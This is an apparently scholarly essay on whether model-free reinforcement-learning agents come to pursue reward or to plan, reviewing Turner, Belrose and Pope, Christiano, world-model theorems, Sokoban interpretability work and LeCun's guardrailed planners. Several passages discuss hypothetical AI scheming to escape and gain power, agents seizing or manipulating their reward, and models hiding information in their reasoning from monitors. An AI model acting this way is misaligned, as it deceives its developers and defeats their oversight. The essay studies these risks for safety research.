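Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2022 about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He argued that training on reward shapes an agent but does not generally make reward its goal, although many people assume it does.

In a policy-gradient update, the reward enters only through the return G, which scales the change to the network's weights. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the successful action. The network therefore need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

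In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update that strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button if it later learned what the button does, since training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it. A capable robot that aims to clear up rubbish could even have a reason to leave the button alone, if it predicted that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

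Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, even eventually, although it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for agents that care about anything that always accompanies the reward. If the person presses the button exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, an agent that cares about rubbish scores as well as one that cares about the button. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

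Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, turns this into a general account of values. It holds that past rewards build up many separate drives in an agent, called shards, which particular situations activate. Millidge regards shard theory as a description of learned policies, and says that for planners reward "is very much the optimization target". Turner agrees in the extreme case of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation that plans to maximise reward. He suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search done when it acts.

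Turner has shown that an agent trained on reward need not seek it, but he has not ruled out that it will. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training can strengthen those thoughts like any others. In 2025 Turner added that he had not appreciated how language models affect this argument. Their earlier training data includes text about rewards and tests, so they can have such thoughts when reinforcement learning starts, and it may well reinforce them. He now treats whether agents will seek reward as an empirical question. Model-free training can also produce networks that plan internally, in which case the simple form of the update is a poor guide to what the finished network pursues.

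### Belrose and Pope on scheming

Belrose and Pope use similar reasoning against the fear of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. They are answering a counting argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. On this argument, training should usually produce a schemer, because a huge variety of goals would give an AI a reason to behave well during training and scheme later, while only a few goals are the ones its developers want.

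Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, but the network learned to add numbers it had not seen. Counting the possible functions is therefore a poor way to predict which one training will find.

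Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce an agent whose goal is stored separately from the machinery that pursues it and could be swapped for another. They quote another essay by Millidge, which argues that such flexibility requires the agent to keep information that is useless for its current goal, so training should favour specialised habits instead. Belrose and Pope treat reinforcement learning as a generalised form of imitation, in which the policy copies its attempts that went better than expected and moves away from those that went worse. On this view, developers can learn most about an AI's future goals from the behaviour in its training data. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

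Commenters, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that a proper counting argument gives simpler functions more weight. Addition is much simpler than a list of 992 correct answers followed by nonsense, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Goals are harder to predict this way, because a capable agent that understands its situation could behave well in training to further almost any long-term goal. Good performance would then be weak evidence of which goal it has, and the simplest goal might not be the intended one.

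Belrose and Pope refute the naive counting argument, but their figure of 0.1% depends on a much stronger assumption: that training seldom produces agents that make long-term plans in pursuit of a goal, even though developers now reward agents for completing long tasks that need such plans.

### Planning for as long as it pays

Another commenter complained that optimists treat today's model-free agents as the central case and planning as a small correction. One reply argued that planning would not take an agent arbitrarily far from its learned habits, because search takes computation and an agent will do only as much of it as it needs to perform well.

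Belrose and Pope support the same conclusion with the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation. A classifier (a network trained to sort cases) estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. They argue that even with an enormous N, the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier rather than plot to blackmail the hospital's administrators. One such plan might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate.

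One commenter accepts that computation is limited but draws the opposite conclusion. They argue that a smart agent will keep searching as long as the expected improvement justifies the extra computation, so as computation gets cheaper, it will search more and depart further from habit. AlphaZero, for example, began with random moves and reached superhuman play through planning. The commenter grants that a purely reactive policy may be safe, but says that this is because it is stupid. They argue that nobody could build a general AI that is superhuman at programming, mathematics and long-term strategy without planning, search or a model of the world.

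Each side is partly right, because the risk depends on how many plans the system considers. Suppose the language model proposes a particular dangerous plan once in a million times, and the classifier always gives that plan the best score. If the system considers N plans, the chance that it picks the dangerous one is at most N in a million. With ten plans the chance is at most 1 in 100,000, so a small search keeps the agent close to its usual behavior. With a million plans the chance is about 63%.

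For the same amount of computation, search over a sequence of decisions takes an agent much further from its learned policy than search over a single decision. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and the policy would choose each one time in a thousand. Without search, the agent would complete the plan once in 10³⁰ attempts. If it instead samples 1,000 options at each step, and its evaluator always scores the dangerous one highest, the chance rises to about 1%, although the agent has considered only 10,000 options in all. AlphaZero moved further still from its initial policy because it trained the policy on the results of each search, so that later searches started from the improved policy. Bertsekas's Newton-step result, which another commenter suggested might limit the divergence, concerns how much value a planner misses, not how differently it acts.

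Training can move a policy just as far. Belrose and Pope point out that reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original policy works like a Bayesian update. In its ideal form,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a plan with an old probability of one in a million and a reward 10 points above every alternative. With β at 1, its new probability is about 2%. With β at 0.5, it is 99.8%. A learned policy can therefore end up far from where it started, but the change happens during training, and engineers can test the finished policy before they release it. A planner can make the same leap on an ordinary working day. This seems to be the most solid advantage of learned policies, although it disappears if the agent keeps learning after release.

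In the hospital example, the system chooses silly plans because its classifier has learned only the surface features of past cases. These plans can still do harm, since a patient who never gets an operation may die. An evaluator that could predict the consequences of a plan would reject endless cleaning, but it might also predict that blackmail would work. So the argument depends on the evaluator being weak, which supports the charge that this kind of safety comes from incompetence. That weakness may be acceptable in a narrow system that does one routine job, but developers want general agents to handle new situations.

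### Christiano's plan for benign model-free agents

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already proposed a way to avoid that price. His scheme, from March 2017, tries to make model-free agents that are as capable as any others and also benign, meaning roughly that they have no aims in conflict with those of the people they serve. It has three ingredients:

- Reward learning turns the judgements of a trusted overseer into a reward function, which engineers use to train a faster but weaker agent.
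- Robustness keeps that agent benign in situations unlike its training. The agent may fail at the task there, as long as it doesn't start working towards something harmful.
- Amplification produces a stronger overseer. A human expert might get an hour to think about a question and consult the trained agent thousands of times along the way.

The expert and the agent working together are slow, but more capable than the agent alone. They then oversee the next agent, which again runs fast, and the cycle repeats. If the first overseer is benign and every step preserves this, all the later agents are benign too. Christiano warned that small chances of failure could grow from one round to the next. For instance, if a 0.1% chance doubled each round, it would pass 50% after nine rounds.

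Developers won't use a safe method that costs far too much, so he also estimated the overhead. Suppose reward learning and robustness add 10% to the cost of training. Suppose also that training calls on the overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the agent (0.01%), and that each call costs 1,000 times as much as a run. The total overhead is then

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

Christiano said he would be happy with values like these, which were illustrative rather than measured. Training a series of agents would add to the training time. If each agent took a fifth as long to train as its successor, the series would take 25% longer to train than the final agent alone. Engineers could avoid this by using a single agent that helps to define its own reward as it learns, but such an agent might learn to manipulate the reward, which would then reinforce further manipulation. Christiano suggested having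 the overseer sometimes work without the agent's help, or with help from an older version of the agent.

He thought there was perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. His largest technical doubt was whether the agents could be made robust enough. The strategy covers only components that learn end to end, so he thought model-based reinforcement learning with extensive planning would likely be an obstacle.

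The scheme depends on something close to planning, so it gives less support than it seems to for the view that learned policies are easier to make safe. It resembles AlphaZero's cycle of search and training, but replaces the tree search with a person thinking with the help of many copies of an agent. He still relies on deliberation to make the agents capable, but supervises it.

### What reasoning models have changed

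Millidge recognised that a learned policy might contain a planner, which would lead people to overestimate the policy's safety. In 2022 the design of neural networks seemed to make a powerful internal planner unlikely. A language model produces each token in a single forward pass, a fixed series of calculations through its layers. Search has to repeat many steps and explore different branches, and a forward pass has little room for either.

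Reasoning models have largely removed this limit. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so a long chain of thought links thousands of passes together. A network with 100 layers can perform only about 100 sequential steps before it produces a token, but over 10,000 tokens it can perform about a million. The model can also write out an approach, find a mistake and try another. Millidge had seen the beginnings of this, and described chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". RLVR now trains that capability directly, by rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

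The assumption that a learned policy uses a small, fixed amount of computation per answer has also weakened. A reasoning model can use more computation on a harder problem and often does better as a result. As with a planner, engineers therefore can't judge its capabilities from its training alone and also need to know how much computation it will be allowed to use when it runs.

Millidge's argument about the textbook from 2100 is also somewhat weaker now, because it applies to a model that learns to reproduce the patterns in human text. RLVR instead favours whatever passes the check, including solutions that no person has written, which is how AI systems could solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The argument is still stronger where nobody can check the answer reliably, which may well be true of a method for aligning AI.

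A reasoning model still draws each step from a learned policy, so habits from its training affect which ideas it generates. It also leaves a written record of its reasoning that people can inspect, which a search inside the network would not. But the record may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and Millidge warned that a model could hide information in its output for later passes to use.

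## World models and planning inside model-free agents

A learned policy could also plan in its activations (the numbers that pass between its network's layers as it runs), without writing anything down. To do this, it would need information about what its actions lead to. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that, under certain conditions, any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain this information, whether or not its designers gave it a world model.

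### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that receive a goal as input. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state. Longer goals are sequences of sub-goals, and a goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

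Suppose the best possible agent would achieve a certain goal 80% of the time. An agent with a failure rate δ (delta) of 0.1 must do at least 0.9 times as well, which means succeeding 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. They prove that its choices then fix an estimate of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

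√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for n = 51 and 0.033 for n = 501. If δ is 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 501. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have a fairly accurate model if it stays within that failure rate on very long goals.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. An experimenter asks the robot to push the door ten times, shutting it whenever it opens. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most r times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than r times.

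With r at 2, the left arm gives a 38% chance of success and the right arm 62%. With r at 3, the chances are 65% and 35%. A good agent therefore switches from the right arm to the left when r goes from 2 to 3, and the experimenter can infer that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. The experimenter only needs to see which arm the robot raises, so the robot never has to touch the door.

An agent with a failure rate of 10% may pick the worse option only if that option's chance of success is at least 90% of the better option's, so this agent must answer both questions correctly. An agent with a failure rate of 50% could get both wrong, which makes the switch harder to locate. More pushes help because the proportion of successes then varies less and the better option is usually more obvious.

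Rare events are easier to miss. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.021, so an agent could meet the standard while treating an accident with a 1% chance as impossible. That is a serious gap if the accident is what engineers most want the agent to know about.

The proof also assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered a model that was accurate on average, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

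Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. If pushing opens a door 30% of the time and pulling opens it 20% of the time, an agent that wants the door open immediately should push. It should also push if the figures are 90% and 5%, so its choice does not reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind need not determine any useful estimate of the probabilities. The main theorem also does not cover the cached learner in the two-room building, because its stored values are built around one goal and an experimenter cannot offer it a choice of goals.

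Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that such agents must learn a model of how the world works. They also suggest that engineers could extract this model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. However, the number of questions this method requires is proportional to the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and n. With five actions and n at 50, a world of 20 states requires about 100,000 questions, and a world of a million states requires about 250 trillion. The method also assumes that the agent pursues the goal it is given, so it could not expose an agent that was secretly pursuing a different one.

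### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random and see only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided the agent's failure rate is below one half. This proof requires that limit because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise.

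The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the agent must know the probability in question but never needs to know where it is. In a building where every room looks the same, an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing the likelier option at the start and then wandering at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually visit the right room often enough. As Cifuentes points out, the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the probabilities.

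Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the more realistic assumption that the agent does well on average over a set of test tasks. If the agent sees the whole state, this is enough to recover an approximate world model. If it sees only part of the state, its memory must distinguish past experiences that call for clearly different predictions on those tasks. But different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance in this case doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities. Good performance also doesn't require knowledge that the tasks never test.

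*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any real agent could meet the original standard. It proves that, for any fixed failure rate, an imperfect agent that bases its choices only on the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. It argues that real agents know some parts of the world well and others badly, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error under this guarantee is about 0.043 at n = 51, less than half the original figure, but it never falls below about 0.031, however long the goals are. The paper's check compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so engineers can use it to confirm what an agent knows, but not to learn anything new about the world.

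I think this objection narrows the theorem without overturning it. The original proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, and the experiment worked even with agents that failed badly on other goals.

### Having a model and using it

None of these proofs shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that a policy can contain the information in a world model without using it to choose actions. In principle, an agent that looked up the right action for every goal and situation in a table would satisfy the theorem without planning. No real network could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with their depth. A compact network has to compute many of its answers, and planning is one way to do that, but finding out whether it plans requires examining its internal computations.

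*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding whether a network has learned a world model. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, should be able to recover facts about the world from the network's activations. The same kind of function should fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network may have learned nothing. Researchers should also change the activations and check that the output changes to match. These criteria test whether the network represents the current state of the world, but planning also requires predicting the effects of actions.

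### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The most detailed evidence of planning in a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues designed a network for such problems, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has no explicit world model, but it carries a memory from one move to the next and runs its layers several times before each move. It plays Sokoban better than MuZero and solves more levels when it has extra time, which made researchers suspect that it plans.

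*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trains a DRC agent on 250 million transitions, in levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. By the paper's definition, a planning agent must form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

They first looked for the plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, and each probe used only the numbers for its own square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually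 formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes with an arrow missing.

The team also saw the network revise its plans. In one level, it first planned an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for. It built several routes at a time, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans became more accurate. The network also adapted its plans in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared.

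Accurate probes alone would not show that the agent uses its plans, so the team tested this by editing the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as "never" and the long one as the way to go. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size with random probes.

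| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's own route nearly always worked. Edits to a box's route were less reliable, but much more effective than random ones. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time. These results make it hard to explain the behaviour as a collection of reflexes that merely resembles planning.

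### How the network searches

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism in a separately trained DRC network. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The paper finds that 59 of these store routes and calls them path channels. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels hold the next few moves and others hold moves for later, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

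The network starts its search by marking possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets. Learned weights then extend each route one square at a time, tending to continue straight unless something is in the way. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so an alternative can emerge. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

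Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%. The team also used its understanding of the network to improve it. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 allowed a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. The team found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

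The weights that extend a route encode where a box will be after a push, so the network has learned part of a world model. They are not a complete simulator, and the team could not interpret 21 of the channels.

The DRC network's planning bears on Millidge's doubt that a network's fixed series of calculations leaves much room for search. The network performs only nine layers of recurrent computation per move, but it can search usefully in a small puzzle because it examines many squares in parallel and keeps its unfinished plans for the next move. A much harder problem would need more steps or a larger memory.

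### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a learned system that itself optimises. They worried that training might produce such a system with a goal different from the one the reward was meant to teach. No clear example existed at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues say the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser because it searches for plans and uses learned values to choose between them.

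The agent's learned preference among routes matches the reward in ordinary levels but can differ from it in unusual ones. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions received more reward. But the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks short routes only because they finish connecting a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

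Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how strict a definition one uses. A strict definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly and search for options that score well on it. The Sokoban network represents the value of reaching targets, but its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the search. The term seems fair for the part of the objective that the network represents. The network is still harmless, since it has no information about anything beyond the board and nothing would lead it to behave differently when somebody is watching. The scheming that Carlsmith and Hubinger worry about would also require a system to understand training and have a goal that extends beyond it.

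### A partial replication and a more open world

In October 2026, AI agents repeated part of the Sokoban research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether such players form internal plans. The agents had no web access and did not receive the original results. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They were better at finding plans with probes than at changing the player's behaviour by editing those plans. They did not discover that the player searches both forward and backward when it plans.

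This is only modest support for the original work, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, another AI model did the main scoring, and the agents' training data may have included the earlier paper. Recall is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because a rival AI research system recovered only about 6% of the findings.

Sokoban is a small, fully visible puzzle that rewards foresight. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied model-free agents in ForageWorld, which is larger and only partly visible. An agent searches a 96 × 96 grid for food and water while avoiding predators, and sees only a 9 × 11 area around itself. The agents were trained with PPO and used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found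 food. They tended to prefer places with more animals to eat and fewer past encounters with predators. The team could use the network's activations to predict an agent's position better than chance up to 50–100 steps ahead.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. A commuter's position in half an hour is often predictable, even if the commuter is following a habit and has compared no alternatives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the predicted routes to see whether the agents would change course. The network was also trained to report the agent's position, and when the researchers removed this task, they could no longer predict positions better than chance, so reward alone had not produced this representation. The study is good evidence that model-free agents can learn to use memory flexibly, but only suggestive evidence that they plan.

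The Sokoban team also found signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man game, and in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary, non-recurrent network. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

### When reward teaches an agent to think

A Sokoban network searches as part of the calculation that produces each move. A reasoning model also chooses its thoughts, one token at a time, and reinforcement learning can reward that choice. This is puzzling because a thought brings no reward by itself and doesn't change the world. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains it with a "thought MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent's states, actions and rewards. The paper adds thought states, which are part of the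 agent, and thought actions, which change only the thought state. At each step, the agent either thinks or acts.

The paper first proves that the best possible policy never thinks. Thinking for k steps multiplies the value of what follows by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, so an agent that already knew the right action would do better to take it immediately. Thinking can therefore help only while the policy is imperfect.

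Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best action the agent can take now is worth 0.4. A thought would switch it to another behaviour it has already learned, worth 0.6. Thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so training favours the thought. If the agent later learns to take the better action directly, acting is worth 0.6, more than the 0.54 from thinking first, so training favours acting without the thought.

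A thought can only trigger behaviour that already exists, so the agent's starting policy is crucial. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor and two thought states. At first, the agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thoughts and then walk to the goal. After four rounds it no longer switches when the goal is near, and after ten it never switches.

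They also trained a small network to go to one corner of a 5 × 5 grid after the signal A and to the opposite corner after B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. An agent that could output the signals learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than an agent that could not use the signals. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task. The agent without signals eventually made progress because taking a few steps in one direction also triggered the habit of going to that corner. An agent's ordinary actions can thus serve as thoughts, so its thinking may not all be in one place.

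In a language model, pretraining supplies the behaviours and the text written so far determines which one comes next. Hanna and Corrado tested 11 open models on sums of five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, none got more than about 7% right. When the prompt included the partial sums, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. This shows that useful thoughts can help a great deal, as their theory requires, but not that the models would have produced those thoughts themselves, because the partial sums in the prompt already covered most of the addition.

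According to the theory, reinforcement learning should make a reasoning model think more if pretraining gave it useful skills that thinking can trigger, and should produce little thinking otherwise. A long chain of thought also doesn't prove that the model is planning, because reinforcement learning favors thoughts that lead to better answers, and a thought can do that without predicting or comparing anything.

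We should not expect reasoning models to stop thinking as they improve, even though the best policy in the theory never thinks. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible sums of five four-digit numbers, far too many for a network to memorise, so a model still benefits from working through them step by step. On easier or more familiar problems, training that penalises long answers could remove steps the model no longer needs. Its written reasoning would then be less useful to people monitoring it, even if its answers improved.

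### How much the model-free label predicts

The label "model-free" is a good guide to the behaviour of a simple agent like the cached learner, but for a large network trained on problems that need foresight, it mostly describes how the network was trained. Whether such a network plans depends more on the task, its memory and how much it can compute before acting. Engineers can look for planning by giving the agent more time, changing the layout of its surroundings, or editing its apparent plans, as the Sokoban researchers did.

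The label "model-free" does predict where the Sokoban network's goal comes from. If a wall appears, the network can plan a new route at once. But if its designers decided that boxes should stay off the targets, they would have no separate reward estimate to change, and the network would keep finding routes to the targets until further training altered its weights. It has a planner's flexibility in reaching its goal but is as slow as a cached learner to change that goal. A more capable agent built this way could pursue an outdated or mistaken goal around obstacles that would have stopped a purely habitual agent.

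## The argument that planners are safer than learned policies

Yann LeCun bases his case for the safety of planners on a proposed design in which the agent's goal and safety limits are separate components that it consults whenever it plans. The Sokoban network lacked this separation.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the main parts of a planner. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed sequence of actions. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states. An actor module then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

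The actor starts with a rough proposal and improves it over several rounds. This is efficient because every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost. The agent then acts and replans as in ordinary model-predictive control, except that it learns its world model and part of its cost.

The world model predicts an abstract summary of each future state rather than a picture of it, so it can leave out details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. Higher levels of the model predict further ahead in less detail. In an example from LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown University, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The top level of the plan makes reaching the airport a subgoal, and the level below turns this into going down to the street and taking a taxi. Safety terms called guardrails apply at both levels.

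In the lecture, LeCun describes the agent as searching for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". As a constrained optimisation problem, this means choosing the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁ to

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

subject to Gᵢ(s_t) ≤ Lᵢ for every guardrail i and every step t

Here s_t is the state the world model predicts for step t, and C is the task cost. Each Gᵢ measures one kind of danger, and Lᵢ is the highest level the designers allow.

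In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to produce bad output, but it doesn't add a component that checks the consequences of an output before the model produces it. LeCun also argues that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time.

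That formula assumes a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often find and correct their own mistakes. Planners have a similar problem, because a world model's errors build up over a long prediction. LeCun's remedy is to predict the distant future in fewer, more abstract steps.

### Two plans and a limit

Suppose a planner has found two plans for the same task. Plan A costs 2 and has a 20% chance of causing harm. Plan B costs 5 and has a 0.1% chance. If the guardrail allows at most a 1% chance of harm, it rules out plan A, and the planner picks plan B even though it costs more.

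Now suppose the world model puts plan A's risk at 0.5%. Both plans pass the guardrail, and the planner picks A because it is cheaper. The agent takes a 20% chance of harm even though the guardrail worked as designed.

The planner can also choose badly when its predictions are right, because the equations in LeCun's 2022 paper add up weighted cost terms and contain no hard limits. If the designers add w times the chance of harm to each plan's cost, the totals are 2 + 0.2w for A and 5 + 0.001w for B. The planner picks B only if w is above about 15. With w at 10, the totals are 4 and 5.01, so the planner picks A despite predicting its higher chance of harm. If A's cost before the harm term were lower than B's by 30 instead of 3, w would have to be above about 150.

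A hard limit on risk prevents this trade, but the planner then needs a fallback, such as stopping to ask a person, when every plan exceeds the limit. The limit also treats all risks below it the same. A planner with a 1% limit would accept a risk of 0.9% instead of 0.1% for a trivial benefit.

The case for planners combines four claims: a planner can predict danger before it acts, people can inspect its plan, they can change its objective without retraining it, and its limits apply to every decision it makes. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

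### Foreseeing danger

LeCun gives the example of a car taking a bend too fast. Reinforcement learning might need thousands of trials to teach a self-driving system to slow down, while a person with a basic understanding of physics can predict that the car will skid.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method that tests this idea. It starts with a world model trained on recorded behaviour, such as random movements or safe demonstrations by experts. The system uses the world model to generate hypothetical behaviour, a user scores each step, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict the scores. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, a planner uses it to act in the real environment.

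ReQueST generates four kinds of hypothetical behaviour. The first maximises the reward model's uncertainty, so that the user's answer is as informative as possible. The second maximises the predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The third minimises the predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth differs as much as possible from earlier behaviour.

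Leike and Reddy report a test in a simple two-dimensional world with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, where it could reach the goal without going near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner, near the trap. Agents trained by methods that never showed the user the trap crashed in roughly 70–90% of attempts. ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90% to zero as the user answered more questions. Its agent reached the goal in roughly 60–80% of attempts, so it sometimes failed at the task without crashing.

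In the second test, a car-racing video game, the agent had to cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass. ReQueST's score peaked at nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

These results are good evidence that a planner can learn about a danger without experiencing it. However, simulated users provided the scores, and both environments were simple. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that a good enough world model can be hard to obtain for more complex scenes. A model trained only on safe behaviour must also correctly predict what happens in dangerous states it has never observed, and these predictions matter most.

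### When search finds the model's mistakes

In the two-plan example, the world model happened to be wrong about the cheaper plan. But a planner that considers many plans tends to choose ones whose risk it has underestimated, just as it tends to choose ones whose value it has overestimated.

This can happen even with a correct world model. LeCun's planner allows for uncertainty by sampling possible futures. With two possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million futures, so the planner may be able to test only a few. Suppose it tests each plan on 100 random futures and accepts the plan if no more than one of them ends in harm. A plan with a true risk of 2%, twice the limit, passes about 40% of the time. If the planner tests ten such plans, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%.

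Testing each plan on 10,000 futures, and accepting it only if at most 100 are harmful, would almost eliminate this problem. But extra samples do not help if the model is wrong. LeCun's Harvard slides mention planning for the worst case instead of the average, which helps only if the model includes the bad outcome among its possibilities.

Yoshua Bengio would keep the predictor separate from the agent. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, without pursuing goals in the world. It would assign a probability to each of several theories. It could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent, blocking any action whose estimated probability of causing harm was too high.

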